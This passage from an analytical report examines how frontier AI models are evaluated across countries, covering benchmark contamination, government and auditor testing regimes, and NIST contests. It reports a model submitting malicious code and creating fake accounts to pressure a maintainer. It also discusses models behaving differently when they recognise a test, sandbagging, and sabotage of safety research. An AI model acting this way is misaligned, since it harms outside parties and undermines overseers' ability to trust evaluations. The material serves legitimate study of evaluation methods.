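| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

Baidu's model dropped from first place to last. Its adjusted score of 68.55 probably understates its ability, since a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorized. The matches don't show whether Baidu put the questions in its training data on purpose.

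The same paper repeated an earlier study of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with hidden grading rules. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving any vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. When it was solving tasks normally, its output included such hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. An AI judge counted these cases and may have made mistakes, but the vocal ranges are hard to explain unless material from the hidden tests had reached Moonshot's training data.

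DeepSWE's problems have also become familiar since its release. The researchers ran two Chinese models on 89 of them and on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8 percent on the original problems to 62.5 percent on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Some of the altered tasks may be harder than the originals.

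### Whether Chinese models lose more

The studies do not show that Chinese models in general lose more points than American ones on new questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested no American models, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified tested no Chinese ones, so neither compares the two countries. Both found contamination. Developers in the same country also differ widely. Baidu's model lost more than 11 times as many points as DeepSeek's when the researchers marked leaked questions wrong.

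A fair comparison would give the original and altered versions of the same tasks to models from both countries, with the same settings and computing budget. It would also need people or models that had not seen the tasks before to confirm that the altered versions were no harder. Until someone does this, adjusting the score of a particular model makes more sense than subtracting a fixed number of points from every Chinese model.

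### Models that recognize a test

A language model may recognize from context that it is being tested, and may then behave differently than it would with a real user. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Face matchers don't pose this difficulty, because they compute the same score for two photographs whether the images come from NIST or a border gate.

When a model writes "this looks like a test," it shows that it recognized a possible test, but not that this changed its behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 100 trials and mentions a test in 50 of them. If five of the ten bad trials are among those 50, misbehavior is equally common with and without the remark, so there is no sign that recognition affects behavior. If all ten are among the trials without the remark, the two are linked, but this may be because the scenarios that look most artificial also give the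 model the least reason to misbehave. To show that recognition causes the difference, a tester has to change only whether the model identifies the situation as a test and see whether its behavior changes.

After an accident in its own tests, UK AISI studied how Anthropic's Mythos 5 reasons about whether it is being tested. In July 2026 the model, working on a cybersecurity task, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the episode in simulated copies of the original test. In these copies, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

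Its belief that the targets were simulated may not fully explain the attacks, though. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This falls short of the controlled comparison described above, because what the model says when asked may differ from what it assumes while working on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model writes that it thinks it is in a simulation.

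UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said that they were being tested. This doesn't show that one trend caused the other. Better training could have made the models behave well everywhere, or they could have behaved well because they recognized the test. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

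Good behavior is harder to interpret than bad behavior when models can notice tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed cases. But UK AISI acknowledges that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. It is still working on ways to measure and reduce models' awareness that they are being evaluated.

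### Low scores on purpose

A model could also recognize a test of its abilities and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, it might do so to avoid restrictions its developer would impose after a high cybersecurity score. None of the UK AISI results described here shows this, because these tests measured how models behave rather than the most they can do.

Sandbagging would distort a comparison in the opposite direction from contamination, because a model that holds back scores below its real ability. If the leading American models held back on cybersecurity tests and Chinese models did not, the measured gap would be too small. No public evidence shows such a difference between the countries.

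Testers can't tell from a low score alone whether a model is hiding an ability, since a poor prompt or a faulty agent program would also lower the score. They can look for odd patterns, such as solving hard problems but failing easier ones that need the same skill. If they have the weights, they can also train the model briefly on similar tasks. A large jump in its score after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability, though it may not have been hiding it. CAISI can run this check on any Chinese model with published weights, but would need the developer's help for most leading American models.

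## Testing of frontier AI models by governments and outside auditors

Anyone can download GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 and test it without the developer's permission, but the strongest American models run only on servers that their developers control. An outsider who wants to test one of these models before release, or with its safeguards off, needs the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. Four arrangements covered such testing in December 2026.

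| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | Access | Publication | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | CAISI and other US agencies | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced | At the government's discretion | The developer may change the product |
| UK AISI's agreements | UK AISI | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees | Selected findings | The developer may change the product |
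| EU AI Act | The developer, though the European Commission can run its own | The Commission can demand it | Mostly confidential | Fines, or removal from the EU market |
| White House accord | The company and the auditor it hires | Whatever the company grants | No announced requirement | A board committee checks that the company fixes the problem |

### CAISI's agreements with American developers

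OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta had not joined the program by June, when the White House was pressing it to do so, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

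Few outside evaluators have access as good as CAISI's. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. Experts from other agencies take part in the testing, and its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings.

The consequences of a bad result are less clear. NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements", but other parts of the government can do much more. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively taking them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*,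 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

Developers and the public can't look up which results lead to such measures. An executive order had called for a voluntary benchmarking process, which one contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* described as a landmark shift toward caution. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10. The administration later refused to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached after a freedom of information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations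 called the secrecy "baffling" on X.

An agency has good reason to hide test questions, and perhaps some results, but much less reason to hide whose models it tests, when, and what happens afterwards. NIST keeps only the photographs in its face recognition test secret. It publishes the rules, interface and error measures, and this openness has not harmed the test.

### Britain's access

UK AISI also depends on voluntary agreements. It picks its own tests and publishes some of its findings, including studies of Mythos 5, but it is not a regulator and can't stop a release.

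In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US officials review new models before UK AISI tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This concern is reasonable when a model can find unknown software flaws, since each additional group with access is another possible source of leaks. But a delay also postpones British tests that may find faults the American testers missed.

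*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit another model earlier that month. On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute had kept its staff, money and skill, but its access had been in doubt because the developers were American and the White House had asked them to wait.

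### The EU's legal duties

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the four arrangements with legal force. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations falls into this group. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

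Developers run these evaluations themselves. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which also calls for outside evaluators in many cases. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through the developer's online service or access to the source code.

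Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers send their test results to regulators, who must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little about a model that passes.

The law covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, and publishing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk. A Chinese company therefore has the same duties as an American one. Those duties may be harder to enforce if the company has no business in Europe and people there download the weights.

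### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees the work.

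The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI) agreed to hire auditors by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

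Unlike NIST or CAISI, these auditors will have to judge whether a company's controls work, which may involve no new measurement of what its models can do. Two companies with equally dangerous models could get opposite findings if only one monitors its model well. The audits could therefore be very useful for safety while adding nothing to a comparison of American and Chinese AI capabilities.

The accord names no auditors and is not legally binding (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. Companies kept the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments very unevenly, so the signatures alone are weak evidence that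 all six companies will keep these.

Professional auditors want rules for their own trade. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor's commentary, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them with poor work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from rules that favor accredited firms, but the problem is real when the company being audited picks the auditor.

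Suppose a company's controls have a serious fault, and each of five auditors has a 20 percent chance of missing it. An auditor picked at random misses it 20 percent of the time. If the company could have all five look in private and then present only the most favorable report, the chance that at least one had missed the fault would be

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

This assumes the auditors err independently. If they all use the same checklist, they will tend to miss the same things, and shopping around will help the company less. A company could get much of the benefit for less money by asking each firm about its methods and hiring the least demanding one. NIST prevents this kind of selection in its face test by not letting developers withdraw software once NIST has received it. An equivalent rule for audits would require companies to disclose every auditor they engage, or have someone else assign the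 auditor.

### Which features of the face test carry over

| Feature | NIST's face test | Tests of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden data | NIST runs the software on its own computers | Works the same way for open weights, but an online service receives the questions |
| Identical conditions | Same pictures and time limits | Tools, computing budgets and safeguards often differ |
| Named publication | Every entrant that completes the test | Common for Chinese models, rare for unreleased American ones |
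| Repeat testing | Same photographs for years | Tasks wear out, and developers change or retire models |
| Free entry | Any organization, with no fee | By agreement with an agency, or through a paid auditor |
| Foreign entrants | Developers send their software | CAISI downloads Chinese models without an application |

A model's size mainly adds to the cost of a sealed entry. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, and needs a group of expensive chips to run, but CAISI already runs large Chinese models on its own cloud servers.

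Secrecy is a harder problem in testing frontier AI models than in testing face recognition. A face recognition company gives NIST a compiled program that reveals little about how the company made it. To be tested the same way, an AI developer would have to hand over its model's weights, which are its most valuable asset, and anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. Evaluators therefore usually test the model through the developer's own servers, which means sending the developer the test questions. A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip whose contents neither side can read, might one day keep both the weights and the questions secret.

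Testing models under identical conditions is difficult even when evaluators try to. In their joint test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI gave the models the same standard limit of 100 million tokens on a simulated network, but switched off safeguards only for the American models. This probably mattered little, because Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But the same difference in safeguards could decide the result of a biology test if one model refuses questions that another answers.

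No finite test can show that a general model lacks an ability. Kimi K3, for example, failed all 41 tasks at the hardest level of ExploitBench. If those tasks are a random sample of their kind, a model with a success rate of p would fail all 41 with probability (1 − p)^41. That probability falls to 5 percent when p is about 7 percent, so the result is still compatible with success on one task in 14. At that rate, an attacker who used the model on 20 similar targets would have about a 77 percent chance of breaking at least one. Better prompts or tools could also raise the success rate.

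Publication is riskier too, because a detailed account of how a model built an attack could help someone repeat it, whereas a face algorithm's miss rate is of little use to an impostor. Evaluators can usually deal with this by publishing the score and withholding the method. UK AISI and CAISI did publish that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed work on exploits, which was reasonable because Moonshot was about to release the weights and anyone could have found out. With an unreleased model, the developer should have time to fix a weakness before the public hears about it.

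Repeat testing is the only area where open-weight models have a clear advantage. A laboratory can run DeepSeek V4 on new tasks in 2030 and know that it is the same model, but it can do this with a retired closed American model only if the developer keeps a copy available.

### NIST's own attempts with language models

NIST tried to keep most of the face test's rules in its 2026 GenAI Text Challenge, a contest for software that writes or detects text. Under the plan (NIST, 2026), anyone may enter. Teams send a self-contained package that includes any model weights, and NIST runs it on texts the teams have never seen, normally with no network connection. Teams must fix all random settings so that the same input gives the same output, and NIST's report names the teams.

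On advertising, the contest is stricter than the face test, since entrants may not advertise their standing at all.

The rule against network connections exempts systems built on approved online models, and the plan lists OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples. NIST could not expect a contestant to put those models in a package, so it provides the connection. The strongest models therefore take part only as services running on someone else's computers. The plan also includes "Model Origin Restrictions" in its technical requirements, while the face test accepts software of any origin.

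The scoring shows why writing is harder to measure than matching. A detector gives each text a probability p that AI wrote it, and NIST compares p with the truth, which is 1 for AI text and 0 for human text. The Brier score is the average of

(p − truth)^2

A perfect detector scores 0. One that can't distinguish AI text from human text, and always answers 0.5, scores 0.25, so a writing system does best when it pushes detectors' scores toward 0.25. NIST deliberately gives no extra credit for pushing scores higher by making detectors mislabel AI text as human and human text as AI, because it wants writing that resembles human work rather than tricks that exploit a detector.

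A writing system's score therefore depends on which detectors enter. The same system could score well against weak detectors one year and poorly against better ones the next. By contrast, a face algorithm's false non-match rate (FNMR) doesn't depend on its competitors. To compare results across years, NIST would have to keep the old detectors and run them again. It also plans to use human readers to check the detectors' estimates of how many people would believe a text.

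ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a program NIST announced in 2024, differs even more from the face test. It examines an application in three ways. In model testing, NIST checks whether the application does what its developer says. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as ordinary customers might. The pilot used three harmless tasks, including an assistant that discusses television series without giving away the plot. Assessors labeled the conversations, and the testers answered questions about their experience.

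Model testing corresponds to a technology evaluation. Field testing is closer to a scenario evaluation than to an operational one, because the users are recruited and have no real stake in the answer. Red teaming has no close counterpart in the face test, where the photographs do not adapt to the software. Red teaming also makes results harder to compare, since one application may face a more skilled attacker than another.

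ARIA's pilot was meant to test methods and did not rank products or countries. Its design addresses a gap in CAISI's comparisons, which measure what a model can do for an expert evaluator. An assistant might reveal no secrets when asked a fixed list of questions, then reveal one to a patient user in the tenth message.

### Dependence on the evaluated company

CAISI can test open-weight Chinese models without the developer's approval, much as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can buy and crash cars without the manufacturer's approval. To test a closed model, an evaluator needs the developer's servers, documents and staff, and the developer can limit what the evaluator learns without lying.

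In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

The three researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

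The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have a legitimate rule about what its staff may share and still enforce it in a way that frightens them. Either way, an evaluator learns less if employees are unsure what they may say. Written terms agreed before the work starts would help, especially if they specify which staff may speak to the evaluator without a manager present, and about what. The accord's requirement that auditors report to an independent board committee may also help, because people other than the managers under review would see the findings.

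CAISI had no permanent leader in November 2026, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and money. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

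The same article says that the unit had stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. However, the unit published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in September. Its publicly described model assessments from September 2025 onward were all of Chinese systems, with American models used mostly for comparison. Outsiders can therefore read about the security failings of Chinese models in some detail, but must take the government's private findings on unreleased American models on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying on such trust and calls for evidence that others can verify.

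### A test that rivals might share

Chinese and Russian companies sent their face recognition software to an American agency for years, so rivalry alone doesn't rule out a common test. But those companies risked little by taking part and could win customers abroad. A government would gain no sales by letting a rival measure its best AI model, and might reveal a military advantage or the lack of one.

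Joint testing has been easier for allies than for rivals. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. They also jointly published their 2026 work on Kimi K3. This shows that two governments can agree on methods, but they tested either their own side's models with permission or a rival's model without asking the rival to take part.

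A wider network of government institutes formed in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, but not China. In its joint exercises, several institutes ran similar tests on the same model and compared their findings. One exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, without a Chinese government laboratory taking part.

Chinese participants joined a red-teaming exercise that Singapore organized in late 2024, along with people from eight other Asian countries. They looked for cultural bias in models from American, Canadian and Singaporean developers. The exercise is a useful precedent for cooperation on a shared concern, but the participants were not testing for their governments, the subject was not sensitive, and no Chinese model was involved.

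As a realistic first step, an American and a Chinese laboratory could check their testing methods against each other. Both could download the same open-weight model, run it on the same public tasks with the same token limit, and publish the scores without revealing any secrets. If their scores for DeepSeek V4 differed by 10 points, a 10-point gap between countries in either laboratory's reports would deserve little confidence. Agreement within a point or two would make it harder for each side to dismiss the other's results as politics.

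Private questions would need more trust. Each laboratory could write half of them and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its half before testing began. The fingerprint would not reveal the questions, but others could use it later to check that nobody had changed them after seeing the scores. This would address one complaint about CAISI's private tests, but it would not stop either country from submitting a model weaker than its best. Each closed model's developer would also see the questions, so the laboratories could use them only once.

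Neither government is likely to show the other how well its models can attack a power grid. Sharing test results on safeguards is more promising, because both governments have reason to fear a criminal group getting help with a biological weapon from either country's models. A laboratory can report how often a model refuses requests for such help without measuring how good its answers would have been. For open-weight models, it would also have to report how hard the safeguards are to remove.
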